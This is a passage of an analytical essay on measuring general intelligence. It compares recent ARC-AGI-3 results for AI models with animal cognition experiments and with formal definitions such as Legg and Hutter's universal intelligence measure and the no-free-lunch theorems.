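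The competition shows that a system prepared for the test can do well with modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an open Qwen model that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts while it plays. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics card for nine hours. One of the submitted versions had been trained by reinforcement learning on records of the system's earlier play, though not on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices, a good number of which concerned how to play this kind of game.

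A score can't show whether the leading companies trained their models on imitations. Models from three companies passed 97% within about ten weeks. Training on imitations could explain such a fast rise, but so could a general improvement in reasoning and memory that all three made at about the same time.

Results outside ARC can help decide between these explanations, because practice on grid games should do little for unrelated tasks. The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found that, in the same period, leading models went from hardly improving with practice to beating the human median in the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, which looks nothing like ARC-AGI-3. However, TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on a broad index of AI tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. It did better on long office tasks and made up fewer facts, but did worse in areas such as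 banking support and scientific programming.

The model's score on puzzle games rose eightfold while its score on a broad index did not change. This suggests that much of the improvement was specific to exploring and learning small worlds, possibly because of targeted training. The rise therefore does not measure how much the model improved overall.

### What near-perfect scores do to the four views

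GPT-5.6 Sol is a difficult case for the view that puzzle games measure a general capacity. The model can prove an old conjecture, which takes considerable ability at unfamiliar problems, but its score of 7.8% did not reflect that ability. Better memory settings let it show part of the missing ability, though it remained below the average tester on the public games. Low scores in the first half of 2026 were therefore weak evidence about general intelligence.

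High scores have been somewhat more reliable evidence. Faisal reports that ARC Prize linked the year's results to new mathematics, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. ARC Prize thinks such work uses the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. The two kinds of success arrived in the same year, but Sol's proof came before good puzzle scores, which shows that a model can have much of the mathematical ability without scoring well on the puzzles. Still, a model that learns 55 unfamiliar games efficiently arguably has a fairly broad ability. ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence, and notes that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

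AI systems have now met a standard set in advance by those who want to measure human-like intelligence. At its highest reasoning effort, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. If human-like intelligence means learning such games as efficiently as people do, the model had it within this set of games. The result is less impressive if efficiency includes resources other than actions. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 to $16 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved. Frieder's system cost far less, but it scored lower and was designed for the test.

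The results support only part of the claim that the games reward human-specific skills. People saw a coloured picture, while the models received the same grid as text and could not group its squares into shapes by sight. When a system plays better than most people under those conditions, the human way of seeing cannot be necessary for a high score. Language models have plausibly picked up human priors from human writing, and *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* offers some support for this. But that would not support the strong form of the claim, that only humans have these skills, because it would mean a machine can acquire them.

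The weak form has gained support, because the same model gained 37 percentage points when its harness preserved its reasoning. People never lose their reasoning this way, so a test that ignores the problem partly measures how closely a player's memory resembles a person's. But this doesn't explain every low score. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.8% in October, came out after these problems were well known.

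Anyone who thinks each game measures only skill at that game must explain how a model can master games it has never played, where no table of moves or dead squares could have helped. They could make the broader claim that the score measures skill at one format, and some results point that way. In the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the fixed puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small were almost level on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but scored 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in harness may account for part of that gap, and the two tests do require different things, since only ARC-AGI-3 involves exploring.

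A new format would test this claim better than more games of the same kind. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If models that finished training before its format became public did well on it immediately, practice at the format could not explain their scores.

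## What animals show

Animals are better evidence than language models of whether a puzzle-solving ability can arise without people, because language models learn from human writing. If a crow or a rat can work out where a push will leave a box, that skill is not specific to humans. Failure is harder to interpret, because the animal may not see the puzzle clearly, be able to move the pieces, or want the reward.

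### How researchers choose tasks for animals

Many tasks that researchers give animals have a visible reward and an obvious action that does not work. In a detour task, food sits behind a transparent barrier, and the animal has to turn away from the food to get around the barrier. In reversal learning, the animal learns which of two objects hides food. The researcher then moves the food to the other object and counts the animal's mistakes before it switches. A puzzle box keeps food behind one or more latches. Sokoban has something in common with all of these tasks, since pushing a box straight toward its target is often a mistake.

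The same task can suit one species and handicap another. In a classic type of experiment, monkeys solved a long series of problems in which one of two objects hid a reward. The first choice in each problem was a guess, but its result showed which object to choose next. The monkeys' accuracy on the second choice rose from about 65% in early problems to about 98% after about 60 problems. In 1965, Kay and Oldfield-Box gave rats similar problems with solid objects, and the rats reached only about 75% after 78 problems. But when Slotnick and Katz let rats choose between smells in 1974, the rats soon made few errors on new problems, so the results with objects don't establish that monkeys are better at learning how to learn.

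A fair task therefore has to suit the animal's senses, require movements it can make, offer something it wants, and use objects that are about as familiar to one species as to the other. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* adds that puzzles for comparing single animals with groups should be natural, pressing and relevant to the animals' lives. Such puzzles make failure easier to interpret, but evolution may already have equipped the species to solve them.

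Because of these difficulties, the psychologist Euan Macphail denied that vertebrates other than humans differ in intelligence. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* reviews this claim and accepts a critic's reply that, without an agreed scale of intelligence, nobody can say whether species differ. It recommends comparing narrower capacities that researchers can define and measure. Macphail's position is hard to refute because someone can nearly always suggest another obstacle that might explain an animal's failure. The remedy, as with language models, is to remove the obstacle and repeat the test.

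### Why Sokoban on a screen would be unfair to most species

A dog shown the small Sokoban level on a tablet would have to see a flat pattern as a room viewed from above, treat one small figure in it as something it controls, and press the right part of the screen with its nose. The dog has no reason to want a box on a marked square, so a researcher would have to reward it with food, which would arrive only after the last of three correct moves. If the dog pushed the box into a corner, the level would be lost, but the dog's only sign of this would be that no food came.

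Training can overcome some of this. Chimpanzees and pigeons have learned to use touch screens, and a researcher could reward a dog for one-move levels before trying longer ones. But by the time the dog can operate the game, it may have made thousands of pushes, and its success might come from habits it learned along the way.

To tell whether a dog struggles more with the screen or with the puzzle, a researcher could first train it to steer the figure through empty Sokoban levels. If the dog does this easily but fails once a box is in the way, the puzzle is the greater difficulty. Training would not help an ant, which could neither make out the picture nor work the controls. A simpler solution is to build the puzzle out of real objects.

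### Pigeons that push a box

In 1917, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described six chimpanzees in a room with a banana out of reach and a small crate about 2.5 metres from the spot below it. They jumped for the banana without success. One paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate towards the banana, climbed up and took it. Köhler saw this as insight, but nobody knew what the chimpanzee had already learned about boxes.

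*'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984) repeated the problem with eleven birds whose training the researchers controlled. Pigeons do not normally push boxes or climb on them to reach things. The researchers taught some birds to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot on the chamber wall and, separately, to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana. They never rewarded a bird for pushing the box towards the banana. They also left most of the birds alone with the banana out of reach until the birds stopped jumping and flying at it. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box was some distance away, and there was no green spot.

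| Training before the test | Pigeons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a spot, climbing and pecking | 4 | All solved it, three within two minutes and one after 24 |
| The same, but without learning to give up jumping and flying | 1 | Solved it after about 7 minutes |
| Pushing in no particular direction, climbing and pecking | 2 | Pushed the box all over the floor; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
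| Climbing and pecking only | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking only, with the box already under the banana | 2 | Never reached the banana |

The successful birds seemed thoughtful. They stretched towards the banana, looked back and forth between it and the box, then suddenly began pushing the box in the right direction. Bright filming lights had distracted the slow bird, which finished within four minutes once the researchers dimmed them.

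Epstein and colleagues explained the solution as a chain of learned behaviours. Seeing the banana and the box first prompted the birds both to reach for the banana and to push the box, and this conflict made them look puzzled. Reaching soon stopped because it had not worked before, so pushing took over. Once the box was under the banana, the bird was in the situation in which it had learned to climb and peck, so it did not need to foresee the climb when it began to push. The least certain part of the explanation was why the birds treated the banana as a target. Birds that had learned to push the box towards the spot but not to peck the banana ignored the banana in the test. After they learned to peck it, they pushed the box towards it.

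*The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) describes a longer chain. Epstein put the box behind a door, and a pigeon that had learned to open the door, push, climb and peck quickly combined all four behaviours.

These results don't rule out that the pigeons understood what the box was for. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, tested this by adding a second box with blunt spikes and a funnel on top, which made it almost impossible to stand on. The birds had earned equal rewards for pushing each box. A pigeon that understood the problem should have moved only the usable one.

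One bird had solved the problem with a single box in 166 seconds, but failed both tests with two. In the first, it pushed the useless box 138 centimetres and the usable one 108. The other bird reached the banana in all three of its tests with two boxes, but in the second it moved the useless box 302 centimetres and the usable one only 183. When it had only the usable box, it reached the banana in 24 seconds. It could also tell the boxes apart, since it learned within one session to push only the useless box when the researchers rewarded that.

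This is fairly good evidence that these birds did not choose a box by thinking about what it would let them do, but weaker evidence about pigeons in general. Only two birds gave clear results (a third hardly touched either box), and weeks of equal rewards had given them a reason to push both. They had practised standing on other boxes, so they also had to judge from appearance that the spiked one was unsuitable for standing on.

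The box problem is also easier than most Sokoban levels. The pigeon has one box, no inner walls and no need to work out an order of pushes, so it can succeed by always pushing the box closer to the banana. In Sokoban, always pushing boxes closer to their goals soon leaves one stuck in a corner. The experiment shows that an animal can combine separately learned skills in a new situation, a useful and fairly general ability, but it doesn't show that the animal plans.

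The experiment also shows that an observer who doesn't know a player's history can miss a lot. People who watched the films credited the pigeons with human thoughts and feelings. If they had seen only the two birds that never learned to push, they might have concluded that pigeons could not solve such a problem. Epstein and colleagues suggested that chimpanzees and children succeed because of similar experiences, and an adult starting Sokoban has had many more.

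### Ants and people in the same maze

*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which ants and people had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The load fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the most obvious first move is wrong. The researchers built the maze in different sizes with the same proportions.

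The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) compared people with longhorn crazy ants, which are about 3 millimetres long and carry large pieces of food together. The ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine, or in a group of 26. The ants mistook the load they had to move for food and wanted to get it to their nest. The people had volunteered, probably because they liked the idea of a competition.

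To make the conditions more alike, the researchers told some groups of people not to speak or gesture and had them wear masks and sunglasses. These groups could communicate only by pulling on the handles of the load, much as the ants did with their jaws.

Very few single ants ever solved the maze. Giancotti's blog post about the experiment, *My Notes on*, reports that small groups of ants eventually solved it about half the time and large groups every time. People working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts about 60% of the time, compared with about 75% for groups that could talk and about 17% for groups that could not. People did better than ants on average, but the best ant groups beat the worst human groups.

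The large groups of ants succeeded without any ant understanding the maze. In the researchers' model, an ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. In a large group, one newcomer can't change the direction much, so the load keeps going, slides along a wall and often reaches the opening. Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a collective short-term memory. Small groups change direction more easily and wander back into dead ends.

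People instead used what they understood of the layout to ignore many useless positions. Groups that could not talk tended to agree on the most obvious move, which works badly in this maze. Part of the difference may also be physical, because a person at one corner of a large load cannot see the whole maze.

The ants' success depends on always being able to move a stuck load back the way it came, so a mistake only wastes time. If they could push but not pull, as in Sokoban, a load in a corner would stay there, and the same rule would often make the puzzle unsolvable on the first try. A tester who wants to measure foresight should therefore use puzzles with irreversible mistakes. Even then, the tester would have to check that the animals had not evolved a rule that happens to avoid those mistakes.

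Ants sometimes clear the way before a load arrives. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* describes ants removing beads that would block a large piece of food on its way to the nest. In one version of the experiment, a narrow corridor held 70 to 75 beads, and the ants had to remove most of them before the food could pass. This resembles a Sokoban player clearing a passage before moving the important box. As with the maze, the group may prepare the way without any individual ant planning it.

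### The chimpanzee that seemed to beat people

The pigeons and ants did well at tasks that people find easy or manageable, but a chimpanzee called Ayumu became famous in 2007 for one that people find very hard. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, showed him five numerals scattered on a touch screen, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. After a fraction of a second, white squares covered the numerals, and he had to touch the squares in numerical order. A random guess has a 1 in 120 chance of being right.

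The researchers compared Ayumu with his mother, Ai, and nine university students, showing the numerals for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is too brief to look around the screen. Ai and the students did worse as the time got shorter, but Ayumu did about equally well at all three. At 210 milliseconds he was right about 79% of the time, far more often than any of the students.

Each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student had one session. Ayumu, one of the chimpanzees, had also begun learning the order of the numerals at four and had practised a slower version of the memory task from about five. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) therefore let two people practise, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. Cook and Wilson (2010) reported that two students did substantially better than him after enough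 practice.

Tetsuro Matsuzawa was not persuaded, and replied in an interview quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) that this was "something a chimpanzee can do immediately". That is true of the short displays, which Ayumu did well on from his first session, but he had already trained with covered numerals. The students had known numerals for much longer, though few of them can have practised memorising their positions on a screen.

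Practice cannot fully explain the result either. Ai had as many sessions as Ayumu and much longer experience with numerals, yet she scored below the students' average. The three young chimpanzees were generally better than their mothers at the slower task, so age may matter. The study also compared the best young chimpanzee with ordinary students, which would exaggerate a difference between the species even with equal practice.

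Other experiments suggest that chimpanzees have a smaller working memory than Ayumu's score implies. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) reviewed a range of experiments and concluded that chimpanzees can hold and use about two items at once, roughly the same as children of four or five, compared with about seven for adult humans. Ayumu's five numerals may not contradict this if he remembered the screen as a single picture, which is close to an explanation that Inoue and Matsuzawa offered.

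A later experiment with numbers up to 19 shows why a memory test needs a control. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees made more mistakes as the researchers added numbers, even when the numbers stayed visible. Part of the difficulty was putting two-digit numbers in order, so a low score on the test with covered numbers would have understated the animals' memory.

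The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging animals by an exaggerated picture of human performance. A critic may dismiss an animal's success as mere training while forgetting how much training people have had, or may assume without checking that people would pass a test by pure reasoning. Buckner's warning applies to several of these experiments. Cook and Fowler, for example, did not test which of two boxes people would choose after weeks of being rewarded for pushing them. People would probably choose well, but the silent groups in the maze show that people do not always reason as well as one would expect. A fair comparison would use people who have had similar practice under similar conditions.

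### Whether animals have a general factor

So far each animal has done one task. To look for a general factor, researchers have to give the same animals several tasks, as psychologists do with people.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed such studies in *The evolution of general intelligence* and found them consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They distinguished the statistical factor from the ability to reason and behave flexibly. They thought the evidence that the factor reflects this ability was growing for rodents but scarce for primates and birds.

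Studies of animals have reported general factors that account for 30 to 60% of the variation in scores, which looks much like the pattern in people, according to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, found a weaker pattern when they combined 555 correlations between pairs of tasks. The average correlation was 0.19, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.29. The average was reliably positive in all four mammal species and five of the seven bird species.

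The two results are less contradictory than they look. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, r, the largest component of k tests accounts for

```
share of the variation = (1 + (k - 1) × r) / k
```

With five tests and a correlation of 0.19, the factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.19) / 5, or 35%, of the variation. In a small group of animals, chance would push this figure higher. At Spearman's average correlation of 0.47 for people of normal ability, it would be 58%. A study can therefore report a factor that accounts for 35% of the variation even though an animal's score on one task says little about its score on the next. Poirier and colleagues criticise researchers for relying on such percentages, which can mislead when the method is applied badly.

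Animal scores also contain a lot of error, because an animal may be tired or frightened on the day, so the true correlations between abilities may be stronger than 0.19. But some of the correlation may have nothing to do with intelligence, since a hungry or bold animal will try harder at every task that offers food.

Several tasks may also depend on the same simple process. If a detour, a colour discrimination and a puzzle box all reward animals that quickly connect an action with food, scores will rise together even if the animals do no reasoning. Arden and Zietsch (2017) raised this objection in general terms in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, their reply to Burkart and colleagues.

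One way to check the factor is to see whether it predicts anything outside the tests. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but treated it as only a statistical construct until such checks had been made. The study looked for links between the factor and how much the dogs explored and how they reacted to new things. Such links are ambiguous, since a dog that likes new things may simply be more willing to take part in the tests. Nobody seems to have included a box-pushing puzzle in a large set of tests for one species, which would be the direct way to find out whether the puzzle measures anything general in that species.

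### Separate abilities for separate problems

The rival view is that evolution gives each species specialised abilities. Burkart and colleagues treat this as the default assumption that evidence for general intelligence must overturn. When a problem recurs for many generations, an inherited solution is fast and reliable, whereas general learning is slow, may lead to the wrong answer and probably needs more brain tissue. Birds that store food, for example, can have an excellent memory for places without being unusually good at other things.

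Specialised behaviour can look intelligent until something interrupts it. A digging wasp measures a hole before putting a larva and its prey inside. If a researcher disturbs it partway through, it starts again from the beginning. The wasp would look clever on a puzzle that fit this sequence and stupid on a slightly different one. On this view, a species' score on a puzzle mostly reflects how closely the puzzle resembles a problem its ancestors faced. The ants' success in the maze fits this view well, since they normally carry food home through tight spaces.

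But pigeons have no inherited habit of pushing boxes under bananas, so specialisation explains their success less well. They relied on an ability to learn from rewards, which many species share and use for many purposes.

Burkart and colleagues think that minds contain both kinds of ability, and that a skill an animal learned slowly by general means can become as quick and automatic as an inherited one. Speed and ease therefore cannot show whether a skill is inherited. Differences in skills between individuals, and between groups with similar genes, are a better sign of general learning. For example, chimpanzees from groups that use sticks as tools readily see a stick as a tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other groups do not. The corner habit in 2048 is a human example of a learned skill that becomes automatic.

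If minds combine general abilities with more specialized ones, no single score measures only general intelligence or only human-specific skill. A person's Sokoban score may reflect a general ability to learn, a sense of solid objects that other animals share, and human habits learned from maps and video games.

### Animal tasks for programs and children

The Animal-AI project turns tasks from animal research into a test for programs. Its simulated arena contains walls, ramps, transparent barriers and balls that stand for food. In a 2019 competition, developers could train their programs in the arena but did not see the 900 tests in advance. A person can take the same tests with a keyboard.

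In a study published in 2022, Voudouris and colleagues gave a selection of the tests to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared them with 30 programs from the competition. The children and the programs performed similarly at simple navigation. The children were clearly better at detours, at working out where food was by ruling out other places, and at remembering food that had gone out of sight. Both groups did badly at tasks that required using an object as a tool.

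In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are both now old. The models solved some of the tasks without special training but did worse than the children.

The tests cover more abilities than Sokoban does, and they show which kinds of task a program fails. They are less neutral between species than their name suggests. A child who has used a keyboard and played video games has an advantage over a rat that could solve the same detour with a real barrier. The poor results on tool use may also partly reflect how awkward it is to push things around a simulated room without hands. Because animals have done such tasks with real objects and food, researchers can only loosely compare a program's score with an animal's.

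## Can a test favour no kind of mind?

Any format a tester chooses will suit some players more than others. Rats, for example, learn better from smells than from solid objects, and people plan better from a picture than from a list of squares. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid this bias by starting from the theory of computation, which treats a puzzle as a program, however it looks to the player.

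### A formula for universal intelligence

One such attempt is the definition that Schaul and colleagues adapted for their test on random games. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, meant it to apply to any agent, which is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a crow or a program. An environment is anything that responds to those actions, such as a Sokoban level. In full, the formula is

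```
Υ(π) = sum, over every environment μ in E, of  2^(-K(μ)) × V(π, μ)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence, a single number |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All environments that a program can simulate and that never pay more than 1 in total reward |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |

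In a Sokoban level, the agent's actions are moves in the four directions. The agent sees the level after each move and receives a reward of 1 when the last box is in place. Nobody tells the agent the goal, because Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that it understands language. It has to learn what earns a reward, as a dog does when a trainer gives it treats.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests reward the same preference. For example, the obvious next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its fifth value is 58, and anyone who gave that answer would lose the mark. *A Decision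 Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

Specialised programs do badly under the formula. The chess computer Deep Blue would earn a high reward in one fairly complex environment, which the formula gives little weight, and low rewards nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that it has less universal intelligence than a very simple learner that only records which rewards followed which actions. By the same reasoning, FESS, which solves all 90 XSokoban levels, would also rank below that learner.

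### The choice of a reference machine

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the definition non-anthropocentric, meaning that it does not take people as the standard. But the formula leaves one choice open, because a program's length depends on its language, or more exactly on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it.

Suppose there were only three environments: a box-pushing puzzle, a tile-merging puzzle and a game of repeating musical tones. Two agents, Fay and Gus, can expect these rewards:

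| Environment | Fay | Gus | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Merging tiles | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Repeating tones | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 | 2 |

Machine 1 has built-in commands for grids, so programs for grid puzzles are short. Machine 2 has built-in commands for sound. The scores are

```
Machine 1   Fay: 0.9/4  + 0.6/8  + 0.1/32 = 0.30
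            Gus: 0.3/4  + 0.4/8  + 0.8/32 = 0.15

Machine 2   Fay: 0.9/32 + 0.6/16 + 0.1/4  = 0.09
            Gus: 0.3/32 + 0.4/16 + 0.8/4  = 0.23
```

Fay is twice as intelligent as Gus on the first machine and less than half as intelligent on the second, though neither of them has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the machine but thought the effect was small. A program for one machine will run on another with a translator added, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. The added length matters little when programs are millions of bits long, but the formula halves a weight with each extra bit. No program in the example changed by more than three bits, yet a three-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by eight. A translator of 100 bits, which is very short, could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

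In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any strategy a program can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the highest possible. On such a machine, a very short program describes an environment that gives rewards as usual while the agent sticks to the chosen strategy, but never again once the agent departs from it. This environment has most of the weight, so no agent can score much higher than one that follows the strategy. Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own machine, scores close to zero on another machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action.

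A defender can fairly reply that nobody would choose such a strange machine, and I doubt that any ordinary programming language would rank a motionless agent above a flexible learner.

 

It is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt that weighted each machine by how easily other machines could simulate it, but the calculation had no stable answer. Requiring a short translator to some sensible machine still leaves somebody to choose that machine. The formula is therefore more reliable for large differences between agents than for close contests such as the one between Fay and Gus. A test that samples games from a description language such as PuzzleScript has the same weakness.

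### No free lunch, and why general ability is still possible

By the no-free-lunch theorem, all players do equally well on average if a test gives every problem the same weight, which might seem fairer than favouring simple ones. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, by Wolpert and Macready, proves this for methods of searching for the best option.

For example, each of four boxes in a row either holds a coin or is empty, which allows 16 arrangements. A player opens box 1, finds a coin and may open one more box. Fay thinks coins lie close together, so she opens box 2. Gus thinks they are spread out, so he opens box 4. Eight arrangements have a coin in box 1, and each of the other boxes holds a coin in four of those. If all 16 arrangements are equally likely, Fay and Gus have the same chance of finding a second coin, and so does someone who chooses at random.

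If coins always lie in an unbroken run, only four arrangements with a coin in box 1 remain: coins in box 1 alone, the first two boxes, the first three, or all four. Fay finds a coin in three of these and Gus in one. In the four arrangements that this rule excludes, Gus would have found a coin in three and Fay in one. Wolpert and Macready (1997) describe this trade-off in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*: a method that gains on one class of problems loses on another.

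The loss matters only if the other class of problems turns up. Igel and Toussaint (2004) state in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* that, for a finite set of equally likely problems, all methods tie if and only if shuffling any problem in the set always produces another in the set. Unbroken runs fail this condition, because swapping boxes 2 and 3 can split a run in two.

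Sokoban fails it as well. If the results of its moves were shuffled, a wall might stop the keeper in one corner but not in the next, and nothing learned in one place would help in another. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about also share a great deal of structure, and that a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from data that have a simple structure. Hernández-Orallo similarly notes that some agents can be better than others in general if simple problems are given more weight.

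The theorem allows a player to be better than others across the many problems of a world with regularities, though not in every conceivable world. A test of that ability still favours minds that expect regularities. This bias is much milder than one towards human eyesight, since crows, people and programs are all subject to the same physics.

### People and a simple program take the same test

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) turned these ideas into a test that both people and programs could take. The player moves through a space of three to nine cells, where random connections determine where each action leads. Two other figures, called Good and Evil, move by repeating a fixed pattern of actions. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. The player does not know which is which and has to work out where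 the next reward will be.

Each test had seven exercises, one for each number of cells, with 350 moves in total. Rewards ranged from -1 to 1, and a player who moved at random could expect to average 0. Twenty students and staff from a university department took the test on a screen with coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that nobody could identify Evil from its symbol. The program received a description of what each cell contained. It used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates it after every move.

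| Player | Average reward | Standard deviation | Correlation between reward and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 | -0.26 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 | -0.44 |

Complexity here is the length of Good and Evil's pattern after compression. People and the program both did worse as it rose, which suggests that it tracked difficulty for both. The difference between their average rewards was not statistically significant. Judging from the reported statistics, people's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.09 below the program's to 0.05 above it.

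Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the Q-learning program was not very intelligent, so they concluded that a test that could not separate it from people was missing something. There is independent evidence for their opinion, without which it would seem circular to judge the test by who they thought ought to win. The program learns by filling in a plain table, which needs an entry for every situation, and even a modest Sokoban level can have hundreds of thousands of positions. A learner of this kind could not fill in much of such a table in 350 moves, whereas the people in the study could also read, drive and do research.

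The experiment's setup favoured the program to some extent. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for it, with 1,000 practice sessions each, and kept the best. They had also simplified the environments. But they suspected that the main problem was the weight the theory gives to simple environments. Good and Evil repeat short patterns and never react to the player, so there is little to understand. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted more weight on environments that respond to players, and in which players build on what they have learned and interact with others.

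That would probably make a better test, but it would lose some of the neutrality the theory was meant to provide. Someone has to decide how much social ability should count, and that decision might be unfair to a solitary species.

### What a universal test has to adapt

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, draw a different lesson from the experiment. They say the prototype may well have been universal, in the sense that any kind of player could take it, but that it did not measure intelligence properly.

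A test that is universal in this sense must keep the task the same while changing the interface to suit the player. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention Kate Allatt, who would have scored zero on a spoken exam. Her doctors believed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking.

An interface should neither add information nor hide any. One precise version of this rule requires the positions in two versions of a test to correspond one-to-one. The Sokoban level disguised with letters meets this requirement. So does the 2011 test written as a raw string of characters, but people would typically do much better with the picture.

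One-to-one translation is not enough to keep a test fair, though. A tester could label every Sokoban position with the number of pushes still needed to solve it. A player could then solve the level by always choosing a push that lowered the number, even though the labels would add no information in the strict sense, because anyone could calculate them from the position. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recognise that the translation itself may take computing, so a fair interface needs further limits. A harness that finds every red square for a language model raises the same question of how much computing the interface should do.

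Speed has to adapt too. The 2011 test assumed about four seconds per action, which would be far too fast for some players and far too slow for most programs. In the full version that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe, the environments start simple, then become faster and more complex as the player succeeds. The score reflects how far the player gets, and a tester can stop at any time and still have a rough result.

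Rewards are harder to choose. A pigeon will work for grain and a person for money or pride, but a tester may not know what an unfamiliar kind of player wants. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo consider such cases, and even cases in which the tester has not yet recognised that there is a player. Until the tester finds a reward that works, the player could score low because it doesn't care about the reward.

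But if each player should have the interface that suits it best, its score depends partly on how hard somebody looked for that interface. A crow has no engineers to do this, but GPT-5.6 Sol does, and its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when they changed two settings.

### Separating how general a player is from how capable it is

Another approach keeps the same interface and looks more closely at the pattern of a player's results. In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) expressed in formulas the idea that a general player succeeds reliably up to some level of difficulty, and he and his colleagues published a more developed version in 2021. The formulas measure how general a player is separately from how much it can do.

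Suppose that three people each try 50 Sokoban levels, ten in each of five bands of difficulty.

| Player | Band 1 (easiest) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Ivo | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Jo | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 2.2 |

Capability is the sum of the success rates, so Ivo's is 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 3.0. The other two figures come from

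```
m          = sum of (success rate × difficulty at the middle of the band)
spread     = √(2 × m - capability²)
generality = 1 / spread
```

If the first band covers difficulties from 0 to 1, the second from 1 to 2 and so on, the midpoints are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Ivo's m is 0.4 + 1.05 + 1.5 + 1.75 + 1.8 = 6.5, so his spread is √(13 - 9) = 2. Hana's m is 4.6, so her spread is √0.2, or about 0.45. A player who solved every level up to some difficulty and none above it would have a spread of 0 and infinite generality.

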